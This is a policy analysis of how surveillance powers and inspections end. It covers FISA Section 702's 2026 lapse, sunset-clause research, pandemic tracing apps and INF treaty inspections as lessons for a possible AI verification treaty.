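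Privacy-minded members of both parties wanted the FBI to obtain a warrant before searching Section 702 data for Americans, but they had lost this argument at earlier renewals. In June, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence, and even Democrats who liked the programme refused to vote for it. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218 on 11 June. Section 702 expired the following day. This was its first significant lapse, though it had lapsed very briefly in 2024 when the Senate missed a midnight deadline.

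Collection continued anyway. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that oversees this kind of spying. The certification describes how the agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. If the court approves it, the agencies may collect for up to a year and send directives to companies. The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026.

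The 2008 law also contains a savings clause, which keeps some activity lawful after the law that authorised it has expired. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that orders, authorisations and directives already issued under Section 702 stay in force until their own expiry dates. The authority Congress granted ended in June 2026, but the court's approval runs until March 2027, so collection can continue for about nine months after the law's expiry.

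The court gave its approval 34 days before the original April deadline, so the agencies could have kept collecting for almost eleven months past it even if Congress had passed no patch. Officials who can renew a permit just before the law authorizing it expires gain nearly an extra term. An AI treaty that relied on yearly inspection permits could have the same effect. Its drafters could prevent this by making every permit end with the treaty, though they might still want a few extra weeks for removing equipment and deleting data.

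#### How firm is the savings clause?

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was only partly right when he said before the lapse that nobody had tested the argument for continued collection in court. A court had tested the principle under a predecessor law from 2007, which had a similar clause. That law expired in early 2008, while the government was trying to make Yahoo obey a directive. The surveillance court ruled that directives issued before the expiry remained valid and that it could still enforce them. An appeals court upheld the decision but did not discuss the lower court's jurisdiction. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) adds that Congress later strengthened the clause.

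Companies have little reason to resist a directive again. The law still protects those that obey from customers' lawsuits. Companies that refuse face fines of $250,000 a day or more, and the surveillance court has 30 days to decide a challenge, according to Goitein in Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). No company's refusal had become public by early December.

Before the lapse, the programme's supporters had warned that the country would be blind to threats without it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that roughly 65 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on the authority. A month later the urgency had gone, which Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) attributes partly to continued collection. The lapse is therefore weak evidence of whether the United States could manage without the programme, because the country hasn't had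 to. It does show that a savings clause weakens a deadline for both sides, since supporters can't point to an immediate loss of intelligence and opponents don't get the shutdown even if they win the vote.

#### What Congress and the courts have done since

Congress had not restored the law by early December 2026. Over the summer, Democrats waited for an acceptable intelligence director, while Trump wrote that he would not approve a renewal without an unrelated elections bill. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, so the programme's supporters hurried to renew it. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a Republican plan to attach the renewal to the defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, before the new members arrive. Himes argued for acting at once because "a very different 702" would emerge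 next year. Three senior officials, including the CIA director, wrote to Congress that delay would put lives at risk.

More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. After eighteen years, the sunset clause may yet produce a narrower law, but no decision-maker seems to expect the programme to close.

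The surveillance court continues to supervise the surviving orders. Its March ruling, which keeps the programme running, remains secret, even though the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for it to be published within 15 days of an April letter. On 24 November the privacy group EPIC sued for the ruling's release, saying it describes "major compliance problems". Publication was 72 days overdue by then, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026).

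If nothing changes before 17 March 2027, the agencies will have to use the older part of FISA. According to the Congressional Research Service, they would generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could hardly file 350,000 such applications, and many targets would not qualify, so most of this collection would have to stop or continue on another legal basis. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Cotton and Grassley, wrote to the administration asking it to look for other lawful methods and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. President Bush kept export controls in force in a similar way after their statute expired in 2001.

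### Section 215 and Britain's temporary acts

One American power from the same period did eventually lapse for years, perhaps for good. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, let the FBI obtain a court order for almost any business records relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. The National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The section was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it. After the contractor Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection in 2013, Congress let the section lapse for a day in June 2015 and then restored it in a narrower form, under which the phone companies would hold the records and the NSA would request specific ones.

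Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal that spring. House leaders abandoned the final vote after Trump threatened a veto and many members of both parties turned against the bill. The FBI returned to using a narrower provision from 1998, which covers the records of a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it did not revive Section 215.

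This law also had a savings clause, which preserved the power for investigations that had begun before the expiry date and for offences that had begun or occurred by then. The clause set no final date, so agents could in principle use the old power for decades in a case against a long-lived organisation such as al-Qaeda, but not in a new investigation. The clause in Section 702 allows much more to continue, but only for months.

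The two laws probably fared differently because one was more useful than the other. The NSA had already given up the narrower phone-records programme in 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. No official could say that most of the president's briefing depended on Section 215. This fits the critics' view that governments weigh costs and benefits rather than simply hoard power, although doing so took 18 years in this case, and the agencies supplied most of the evidence on benefits.

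Britain's experience supports the ratchet hypothesis better. Bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people on 21 November 1974, and eight days later Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The act allowed police to hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and question travellers at ports, and it allowed ministers to expel people from Great Britain. It was due to expire after six months.

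Parliament extended the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, then replaced it with similar acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989. In 1983 an official review by Lord Jellicoe recommended dropping "Temporary Provisions" from the title. Bombings and shootings continued throughout, so the renewals alone do not show that the government was keeping powers it no longer needed. The end of the conflict provides stronger evidence. In 1996 Lord Lloyd, a senior judge, recommended permanent legislation even if peace came to Northern Ireland, largely because of international terrorism. Most of the violence stopped after the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, but Parliament still passed a permanent Terrorism Act in 2000, which replaced the temporary law in February 2001.

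The promised six months had become 26 years, and most of the powers then continued under a new name, though ministers had let the power to expel people lapse in 1998. The acts dealt more with detention and travel than with gathering data, so they are a looser analogy than the American laws. But the justification for an AI regime could change in the same way. States might set it up to prevent superintelligence and keep it to stop terrorists from using ordinary AI models.

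### Pandemic tracking

Governments introduced dozens of contact-tracing systems in 2020, and most of the well-known ones closed. Many used a design from Apple and Google in which phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth and stored them for about two weeks. If someone tested positive and agreed to share the result, their phone uploaded its codes, and other phones compared these with the codes they had stored. The authorities never held a central record of who had met whom, so Germany had no such record to delete when it stopped its app's warnings in 2023.

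Other countries collected more, and the outcomes varied.

| System | Start | Promised end | What happened | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Smittestopp app | April 2020 | December 2020 | Suspended and data deleted in June 2020 | Data protection authority |
| Germany, Corona-Warn-App | June 2020 | No fixed date | Warnings ended in April 2023 | Falling need |
| Australia, COVIDSafe app | April 2020 | When the health minister found it no longer necessary or effective | Closed in August 2022 | Poor results and a change of government |
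| Singapore, TraceTogether | March 2020 | End of the pandemic | Stopped in early 2023 and nearly all data deleted | Government promise, backed by law |
| Israel, phone tracking by the security service | March 2020 | A few weeks | Repeatedly extended, last used in late 2021 | Supreme Court limits and public opposition |
| India, Aarogya Setu app | April 2020 | Six months for the data rules, unless extended | Contact tracing ended, app kept | New use as a health app |
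| Shanghai, health code | February 2020 | None stated | Became a general code for city services | New use in transport and other services |

Australia had the most explicit arrangement for winding down its contact-tracing app. A law of May 2020 made it a crime to use the app's data for unauthorised purposes. It also required the health minister to end collection once the app was no longer needed or no longer likely to be effective. Officials then had to delete the national data store. The app cost about A$21 million and found only two infected people whom human contact tracers had missed. A new government closed it three months after taking office. The deletion rule worked, but officials had little reason to resist it because the app had been of so little use.

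An independent regulator can act quickly, as Norway's did over the country's first Covid-19 app. The app sent users' locations to a central store, and in June 2020 the data protection authority announced that it intended to ban this processing because infections were low and few people used the app. The public health institute suspended the app within days, two months after its launch, and deleted the data. It later introduced a less intrusive app based on the Apple and Google design. An AI regime would have no such regulator unless the parties created one and gave it access to what inspectors held.

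Israel's case is closer to what an intelligence agency might do under an AI treaty. The Shin Bet, the domestic security service, used phone data to find people who had been near a Covid patient. In April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed specific legislation for this, which parliament then passed. In 2021 the court restricted the tracking to people who did not cooperate with contact tracers. Ministers revived the programme for a few days when the Omicron variant appeared, then dropped it. But the Shin Bet kept the database of phone records it had been collecting for counter-terrorism since long before the pandemic, so the capability remained after the government ended its use for Covid.

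India and Shanghai also kept the tool and changed its purpose. The Indian government told parliament in 2023 that it had switched off contact tracing in Aarogya Setu and deleted the tracing data, but by then the app could handle health records, so it stayed on millions of phones. Shanghai residents continued to use their health code for buses and hospitals. China's national travel code, which had little use beyond showing where someone had been, closed in December 2022, within days of the end of most restrictions. Singapore deleted its tracing records except for some that police had obtained in a murder investigation.

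The closure of contact-tracing apps is the strongest evidence against the idea that crisis surveillance generally outlasts the crisis, because the emergency ended at a roughly known time and governments did switch the apps off. But the apps were easier to close than an AI verification regime would be. People could see that infections had become less dangerous, while it would be harder to confirm that advanced AI had become safe. In many countries, citizens had stopped using the apps before ministers closed them. The data also lost value quickly, since a list of last month's contacts has little medical use, whereas a map of every large datacenter would interest a rival's armed forces for years.

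### The French camera trial

Unlike most crises, the 2024 Paris Olympics had a known end date. In May 2023 France passed a law allowing a trial of software that analysed live video from cameras at large events and nearby transport stations. The software looked for eight things, including abandoned objects, dangerous crowd density, fires and people on the ground. The law banned facial recognition and set the trial to end on 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Paralympics closed.

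The law also required an independent evaluation. The evaluation committee reported in early 2025 that the software was more useful for spotting people in forbidden areas than for finding abandoned objects, where it raised many false alarms. By then the government already wanted an extension. Parliament approved one to the end of 2027 as part of a bill on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck it out in April 2025 on procedural grounds, because it had too little connection with the original bill. The council did not rule on whether the cameras were justified.

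The trial's legal authority had therefore ended on the promised date, more or less by accident. Despite the mixed evaluation, ministers soon put the same extension into a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, which the Senate passed in June 2025. The original law had required officials to measure the software's performance but had not specified a result that would end the trial. The regular reviews in the MIRI draft treaty have the same gap.

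The scale is very different. French police could stop using the software without worrying that another country would secretly gain an advantage. Each state in an AI treaty would have that worry, so a disappointing evaluation might lead it to demand better monitoring.

### Which cases do people remember?

Surveillance programmes that survive are much easier to find than those that closed. Section 702 leads to a fight in Congress every few years, along with lawsuits, statistics and campaigns, while Germany's app got only a few news stories when it shut down. Someone who lists emergency powers from memory will therefore tend to list survivors, and will overestimate how often surveillance outlasts a crisis.

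Secrecy biases the record the other way, because surveillance that continues in secret is counted as having ended. During the Second World War, the US Office of Censorship employed more than 14,000 people at its peak to examine mail and telegrams crossing the border. It stopped this work in August 1945, a day after Japan's surrender, and closed within months. Anyone compiling a list in 1950 would have counted this as surveillance that ended with the war. But the army had secretly asked the main telegraph companies to keep supplying copies of international telegrams. The NSA took over the arrangement, later called SHAMROCK, and it lasted until 1975, when a Senate investigation was about to expose it. Inspections under an AI treaty could likewise end on schedule while an intelligence agency kept a secret arrangement with a datacenter company.

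The answer also depends on when the measures are counted. In 2014 Section 215 looked permanent, and in 2021 Israel's phone tracking looked as if it might return with every new variant. The terrorism laws in this comparison are famous largely because they lasted, so they can't show how often such laws last. A fairer test would take every measure that governments adopted in a particular crisis and follow each one for the same number of years. The pandemic apps come closest to this, because researchers and journalists listed them as they appeared, before anyone knew which would last.

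Surveillance tended to end when it had little value to the agency running it and when the public could see that the danger had passed. It tended to continue when officials found the information useful for other work or could point to a threat with no clear end. On both counts, AI monitoring looks more like Section 702 than like a contact-tracing app. Its main advantage is that it would need the consent of at least two rival governments, though that would do less to limit how each government used the powers it had gained at home.

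## Do sunset clauses make laws expire?

A sunset clause makes a law or power expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Well-known laws that have been renewed, such as Section 702, can't show how often sunset clauses work, so researchers have also run experiments on members of the public, counted statutes and compared individual laws. Many temporary laws expire, but security powers often remain in force past their first expiry date. All of this evidence comes from domestic law, so it is an analogy for an AI treaty, but it applies more directly to the national laws that would make companies admit inspectors.

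### What the clause is meant to do

The original US Constitution included something like a sunset clause, limiting army funding to two years at a time. Gersen (2007) recounts Alexander Hamilton's defense of the limit in *Temporary Legislation*, a law-review article. Hamilton expected it to force legislators to reconsider regularly whether the country needed an army, and to vote in front of their constituents. Each vote would also give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm.

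An expiry date also means that a law's supporters have to act to keep it, while its opponents only have to block renewal instead of assembling a majority for repeal. In the first Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued for a time limit on an import tax because without one the president or a single chamber could block repeal.

Gersen also argues that temporary laws should be the normal response to newly recognised risks, because legislators know little at first about how large the danger is or what works against it. A temporary law lets them respond at once and decide again when they know more. The argument applies fairly well to AI, whose risks are also new and poorly understood.

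The most practical reason to include a sunset clause is that it wins votes. Doubters may accept a law for three years that they would reject if it were permanent, since they expect it to do less harm and get a second chance to defeat it. Supporters may accept the end date because they expect to win the renewal vote. If one side usually wins these votes, the clause is a bad deal for the other.

### Do temporary laws pass more easily?

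*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) summarises a study by the economists Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of a random sample of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007–2009. Of the bills with a time limit, 13 percent became law, compared with 5 percent of the others. Fagan and Bilgel's statistical model estimated that a sunset clause increased the chance of passage by about 60 percent on average. However, the model assumed that temporary laws took less effort to enact, and it did not show whose votes the clause had changed.

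*The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) found a similar gap in Israel. Between 1988 and 2018, about 87 percent of government bills with sunset clauses passed, significantly more than the roughly 67 percent of government bills in general. Some of the gap may be due to the kind of bill, since a government that needs a law urgently may both make it temporary and push harder for it.

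The parliamentary record contains direct evidence that the sunset clause changed votes. In 2007 an Israeli committee debated a law that stopped most Palestinians from the occupied territories from joining spouses in Israel. One member, Moshe Gafni, opposed it as a permanent law but accepted it as a temporary one. The committee's chairman thought the law would survive Supreme Court review only if it was temporary.

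Experiments can isolate the effect of a sunset clause because everyone considers the same measure. In autumn 2019, Underhill and Ayres recruited 1,639 American adults online and showed each of them one proposed health law. The law was liberal, neutral or conservative, and it had no sunset clause, an ordinary five-year clause, or a conditional clause that would end it after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked. Participants rated their support from 1 to 7.

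Neither sunset clause had a detectable effect on overall support. The estimated changes were −0.003 points for the ordinary clause and +0.056 for the conditional one, each with a standard error of 0.112. But support for the conservative laws rose from 3.54 without a clause to 3.87 with the ordinary version and 3.92 with the conditional one. The increase came mainly from liberals, while conservatives did not become more supportive of liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromised.

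The asymmetry is less certain than the null result. Underhill and Ayres had expected both sides to respond equally, they did not correct for the number of tests they ran, and the subgroups were smaller than they wanted. Both policy goals, reducing overdose deaths and improving the health of poor patients, were also more popular with liberals. One of their explanations is that, among people who read about a law with a sunset clause, conservatives thought it more likely than liberals did that Congress would keep the law even if it failed. That explanation is still useful for a treaty, because people who expect automatic renewal have no reason to make concessions in exchange for an end date.

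*The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments that come closer to emergency powers. In 2016, the researchers asked samples of Jewish Israelis whether the security service should be allowed to use physical force when interrogating Jewish Israelis suspected of terrorism. The first experiment divided 1,206 respondents among 20 versions of the policy, which differed in how long it had already existed and how long it would run.

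When the policy was new, 60.2 percent approved a temporary version and 55.0 percent a permanent one. The difference was not statistically significant, but only about 240 people saw a new policy, and roughly a quarter of them saw the permanent version. The true difference could therefore plausibly range from 9 points against the temporary version to 20 points in its favour. The second experiment, with 402 people, is better evidence that an end date alone has little effect on approval. In that experiment, 53.3 percent of respondents asked only about a six-month measure approved of it, and 52.6 percent of the other group approved of one with no stated limit.

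The expiry date mattered more when people saw it as a concession. In the second experiment, Motsenok and colleagues offered a six-month version to the 91 people who had rejected the unlimited policy, and about 11 percent, only some ten people, accepted. That would have raised the share willing to accept either version from 52.6 to about 58 percent, enough to decide a close vote. In the first experiment, 11.3 percent of those who had refused also accepted a shorter term. But some people who had approved the unlimited policy then refused the temporary one, so support for the six-month version in that group was only 43.2 percent. A sponsor gains from the concession only if those people keep supporting the policy.

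In the third experiment, 395 people saw all the options side by side and could reject the policy, approve it for one of three periods, or approve it permanently. A temporary version was chosen by 43.8 percent, the permanent one by 17.5 percent, and rejection by 38.7 percent. Most of those who wanted a temporary policy picked the shortest period on the list, whatever its length. The share choosing one year was 12.6 percent when six months was also available and 32.5 percent when one year was the shortest option. People seem to have responded more to an option's place on the list than to the number of months. A negotiator who wants a ten-year inspection regime might therefore benefit from making ten years the shortest term on offer.

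### Is it easier to renew a measure than to adopt it?

The clearest result in the Israeli experiments is that people were more willing to renew a policy than to adopt it. Motsenok and colleagues found that 59.2 percent of respondents would approve the interrogation policy when it was new and 74.8 percent when it already existed. The effect was statistically small (a phi coefficient of 0.14), but 15.6 percentage points is a large margin in most votes. The policy's age hardly mattered, since approval was 72.8 percent after six months and 75.8 percent after five years. If legislators think the same way, a short first term gives opponents little protection, because the measure gains most of its advantage within six months.

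Motsenok and colleagues attribute this to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the existing arrangement. But respondents, who had no information about whether the policy had worked, may have sensibly inferred that a government would not propose extending a failure. They had also heard of no disaster while the measure was in force. The experiment can't separate bias from this kind of inference. It also asked members of the public, rather than legislators, about one unusually harsh policy, and nobody took part in both the original decision and the renewal.

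Legislators sometimes describe a similar effect. In a 2011 debate about a temporary cut to public employees' holiday allowance, Gafni said the finance ministry wanted to leave the expired law on the books so that ministers could later claim they had only extended a date, not voted to take money from workers. Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, the Israeli law professor behind much of the research there, said in *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020) that members of parliament find it easy to approve a law again once there is a precedent.

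Renewal debates are supposed to correct for this by bringing in evidence. The legal scholars John Finn (2010) and John Ip (2013) each examined a series of counter-terrorism laws with sunset clauses. According to Motsenok and colleagues, both found that the clauses had not produced more information or more careful debate. Legislatures often extended the laws without further deliberation. When a law did end, it was usually because of the political situation at the time rather than anything the review had revealed. Underhill and Ayres, however, read Finn as finding a modest benefit to deliberation. These case studies show how a review can fail, but not how often, because each author chose a small number of prominent laws.

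Gersen's own case study is also less encouraging than his theory. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. In late 2002, when the market had already partly recovered, Congress responded by passing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required the government to share the largest losses for three years. In theory, the industry should have been honest with Congress, because a false claim would embarrass it at a renewal hearing. Yet its representatives testified that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable, unlike hurricanes and earthquakes, without stressing that private insurers had long needed government help with those too.

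Gersen also noticed that if insurers treated the programme as temporary, their behaviour during the three years would reveal little about how they would behave under a permanent one. An AI regime would have the same problem. Companies that expected the inspections to lapse could postpone anything controversial, and a quiet first term would then look like proof that monitoring was working or unnecessary.

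### The sunset paradox

In 2013 the law professor Emily Berman combined these two effects in what she called the sunset paradox. If a sunset clause wins votes from legislators who would reject a permanent law, and the law is then easier to renew because it already exists, it may become permanent. The clause could then leave a country with more restrictive law than it would have had without one.

Whether this happens depends on the size of the effects. Suppose a permanent version of a law would pass with probability *p* and then last *L* years on average. A temporary version would pass with probability *q*, run for terms of *d* years, and win each renewal with probability *r*. The expected number of years in force is

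permanent: p × L

temporary: q × d ÷ (1 − r).

In an example with invented but reasonable values, a permanent bill creating a disputed power has a 50 percent chance of passing and would last 50 years, giving 25 expected years in force. A sunset clause that raised the chance of passage by 60 percent, as in Fagan and Bilgel's estimate, would bring it to 80 percent. With five-year terms, the temporary law would be in force for an expected 8 years if half of renewals succeeded, and for 40 years if nine in ten did. The sunset clause therefore reduces the expected time the power exists only if the renewal rate is below 84 percent, and increases it at higher rates.

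The calculation assumes that every renewal is equally likely and ignores changes to the law along the way, which can matter a good deal. Congress set up the terrorism insurance programme for three years, then renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. Over that time, Congress also raised the losses needed to trigger federal payments from $5 million to $200 million, and insurers now carry much more of the risk.

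Motsenok and colleagues regard their results as support for the paradox, but the results support it only partly. The experiments found a solid advantage for existing measures, while temporary measures got a boost only when people could compare them with something else. This is not a strong objection, because real legislatures can nearly always make such a comparison. A bigger gap is that no one has followed a set of laws that passed because of their sunset clauses and counted how many became permanent.

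### How often do temporary laws end?

The broadest count comes from Israel, where Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in the Hebrew article *שעתן היפה של הוראות־השעה?*, searched the national legislation database and found 607 laws passed between February 1949 and June 2018 with "temporary provision" in their titles. The number rose from 23 in the first decade to 172 in the last, and their share of all legislation rose from 3.9 to 12.8 percent. The count excludes temporary laws without that label, such as Israel's 1999 ban on human cloning, which parliament first passed for five years and later extended more than once.

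Earlier work on the same laws found that most had expired, contrary to the common view that temporary laws rarely do, according to Bar-Siman-Tov's summary, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*. This is the strongest evidence that end dates can work, but it covers laws of every kind. Israeli temporary laws have dealt with two-year budgets, housing shortages and permits to shoot crows, and many covered a single event or filled a gap until parliament passed something better. Laws like these expire because nobody needs them any longer, so the result doesn't show how often a security power expires while the agency using it still wants it.

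There is no comparable count for security powers, and nobody seems to have calculated a general renewal rate. The closest evidence is the record of individual statutes, where outcomes have varied. Sixteen sections of the USA PATRIOT Act, including Section 215, were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and set new expiry dates for Section 215 and one other section.

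| Law | First term | Who could renew it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 16 surveillance sections of the PATRIOT Act | 4 years | Congress, by a new law | 14 became permanent in 2006 |
| US, ban on certain semi-automatic weapons | 10 years | Congress, by a new law | Lapsed in 2004 |
| Canada, preventive arrest and compulsory questioning in terrorism cases | 5 years | Both houses, by resolution | Lapsed in 2007, restored in 2013 |
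| Israel, limits on Palestinian family reunification | 1 year | Government, with parliament's approval | Extended for 18 years, lapsed in July 2021, restored in March 2022 |
| Israel, guards taking work firearms home | Short periods | One minister | Still in force after five years of extensions |

The lapses fit Finn and Ip's finding that politics decides these votes. Canada had a minority government in 2007, and the opposition parties defeated the extension by 159 votes to 124. In Israel in 2021, Benjamin Netanyahu's party voted against extending limits on family reunification that it had always supported, to embarrass the coalition that had just replaced it. The vote was tied, so the law expired, but the interior ministry kept holding up applications for months, until parliament passed a new version. Two of the three lapses in the table were reversed, so looking only at whether the laws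 expired would overstate how well the clauses worked.

These five cases are well known and aren't a representative sample. They do show that a power can lapse even when ministers want to keep it, and that a later parliament can restore a power that an earlier one let lapse.

### When the deadline applies to an agency

An AI regime would need an inspecting body as well as laws, and American states have tried putting expiry dates on agencies. Between 1976 and 1982, 36 states adopted systems that would close agencies after a set number of years unless the legislature continued them. A survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney, cited by Underhill and Ayres, found that 12 states had given up the reviews by 1990. These states blamed the cost, lobbying by affected groups, low public interest and the small number of agencies that closed.

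Texas kept its system, and supporters usually cite it as their example. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, normally reviews each agency every 12 years. Staff investigate whether the state still needs the agency, the commission holds hearings, and the legislature then considers a bill to continue it, usually with changes. If no bill passes, the agency closes.

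The commission, which has an interest in showing that it is useful, reports that the process has abolished more than 90 agencies since 1977 and saved or raised about $1 billion. In over half of the closures, another agency took over some of the work, and nobody knows which closures or savings the legislature would have made anyway. The figures are still some evidence that regular review can produce mergers and reforms, and occasionally a real closure. Most of the agencies that closed were small, and none monitored a foreign rival.

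In Texas, an agency that the legislature declines to continue may operate for up to a year to finish its business, after which its property and records pass to another state body. This is an orderly way to close an office, but it would be the wrong default for an inspectorate that holds many commercial and military secrets, because another body would still hold its records, the most sensitive part of the regime.

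A deadline also gives politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. Hardly anyone wanted the board to close, but Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick wanted a law on which public toilets transgender people could use. The need to renew the board helped force the governor to call a special session. Legislators renewed the board within weeks, and the toilet bill failed. A government could likewise use the renewal of an AI verification regime to extract concessions on trade or Taiwan from a partner that needed the inspections more.

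### What makes a deadline real?

Who can renew a temporary law matters in these cases. A minister's signature was enough to extend the Israeli rule on guards' firearms, and campaigners complained that ministers kept extending it while nobody collected data on its effects, although guns kept at home had been used to kill women. When the dispute reached the Supreme Court in 2020, one judge asked, "How long does a temporary provision remain temporary?" Kotler Hadari reports that most of Israel's temporary pandemic laws had no procedure for extension, and that the few procedures mostly left the decision to the government. Bar-Siman-Tov wants parliament to keep the power to extend such laws. All three laws in the table that lapsed needed the legislature's approval to continue, although the PATRIOT Act shows that requiring a full vote doesn't guarantee a lapse.

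Motsenok and colleagues go further and suggest requiring a larger majority for an extension than for the original law, or making legislators repeat the whole process, so that renewal feels like a new decision. No one has tested whether either change would remove the 15-point advantage, and both would make accidental lapses more likely.

Legislators need evidence early enough to use it. Bar-Siman-Tov describes Israeli debates in which officials produced their data on the morning of the vote, with the law about to expire. He recommends that every temporary law state what information officials must collect and how often they must report it to parliament. The American weapons ban did include an evaluation, and the researchers thought any effect on gun violence was probably too small to measure reliably. Congress let the ban lapse, but Republican control of both chambers explains that better than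 the research does. Members who had supported renewal still supported it afterwards.

A conditional sunset clause is meant to give evidence more weight by tying the law's survival to the result of an evaluation. Underhill and Ayres distinguish two forms. In the first, a law that fails its evaluation lapses, and one that passes still needs a vote to continue. In the second, a law that passes stays in force automatically. The second form would suit people who fear that unrelated politics will end a useful regime, but it leaves the real decision to whoever conducts the evaluation. Success is also hard to define for inspections. If inspectors found no violations in five years, one side could say that the inspections had deterred cheating, and the other that no one would have cheated anyway.

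A law's purpose probably matters more than how its sunset clause is drafted. Temporary laws end most easily when they deal with an event that ends, or when a replacement is already being prepared. An AI verification regime, like counter-terrorism powers, would probably have neither advantage. Domestically, the officials who ran the monitoring would also be the main source of information about whether it was still needed.

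### Would a treaty be different?

A treaty that needs every party's consent to continue would be much easier to end than a domestic law. Suppose the United States and China each have a 70 percent chance of wanting the regime to continue when the sunset date arrives, and decide independently. If both must agree to renew it, it continues with probability 0.7² = 49 percent. If it stays in force until both agree to end it, the probability is 1 − 0.3² = 91 percent. Only the default differs between the two cases. This is Gerry's argument about the import tax, applied to the choice between Finke's five-year agreement and MIRI's open-ended draft. The calculation is simplified, because each government would watch the other and either could withdraw.

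American surveillance laws also need consent from more than one body, but the two chambers of Congress and the president often share a party, hear the same warnings from the same agencies, and face the same voters if an attack follows a lapse. Two rival governments would have separate intelligence and conflicting interests, so existing measures may have less of an advantage between states. They would still have some, because diplomats also find it easier to extend an agreement than to negotiate a new one. Arms treaties with inspections and end dates are a better test of this than any domestic law.

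A high chance of lapse has a drawback for an AI treaty. A state that regrets letting a surveillance law expire can pass another, but if Barnett is right about which losses of control are irreversible, two governments that let inspections lapse during a tariff dispute might not get a chance to restore them.

An end date would probably win votes for a treaty too. A US president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and an end date might win over a few senators who would otherwise refuse, just as it won over about one in nine of the doubters in the Israeli experiments. Underhill and Ayres's result suggests that a government that took the date seriously would lose out if the other government assumed that renewal was a formality, because it would make concessions for an end date that the other considered worthless.

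The evidence applies most directly to each country's own legislation. If Congress authorised inspections for only three years under a ten-year treaty, a fight over renewal like the one over Section 702 could put the United States in breach without anyone deciding to leave. China's leaders would run little risk of that, because their legislature very rarely votes down what they propose. The same clause would therefore make American participation less reliable than Chinese. If the inspection powers had no expiry date, they could outlast the treaty. Drafters could avoid both problems by making the national powers expire when the treaty does. A later legislature could still grant the powers again, but it would have to do so openly and without a treaty to justify them.

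## How have inspections with a fixed end date ended?

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban had no end date, but each side could inspect the other for only 13 years, and inspections stopped on the agreed day, 31 May 2001. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal and the New START treaty also had expiry dates, but inspectors lost access years before those dates. All three agreements are only analogies for AI, because missiles and uranium are much harder to copy than software.

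### What the INF inspectors did

The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and gave the two sides three years to destroy a total of 2,692 missiles. The treaty text, in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, provides for several types of inspection. In the first 90 days, teams compared the missiles and launchers at declared sites with lists that the governments had exchanged. Other teams watched the host country burn, crush, cut up or blow up the missiles. When a base closed, the other side had 60 days to send inspectors to confirm the closure.

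That work was largely finished in May 1991, when the last missiles were gone. Short-notice visits and continuous monitoring of two factories continued for the full 13 years.

For a short-notice visit, a team announced its arrival in the country at least 16 hours ahead but did not name the site until 4 to 24 hours after landing. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving. Up to ten inspectors could spend 24 hours at the site, or 32 if their escorts agreed. They could visit only the bases and support sites on the treaty's list, including closed ones, and could not enter missile factories.

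The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, about 600 miles east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20, the most important of the banned Soviet missiles, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Moscow Times (2012) recounts that the Soviets might have passed off an SS-20 as an SS-25, so up to 30 Americans lived near the plant and checked what left through its gates. The United States had no comparable factory, so the treaty kept the obligations equal by letting up to 30 Soviet inspectors watch a plant at Magna, Utah, that had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing missile.

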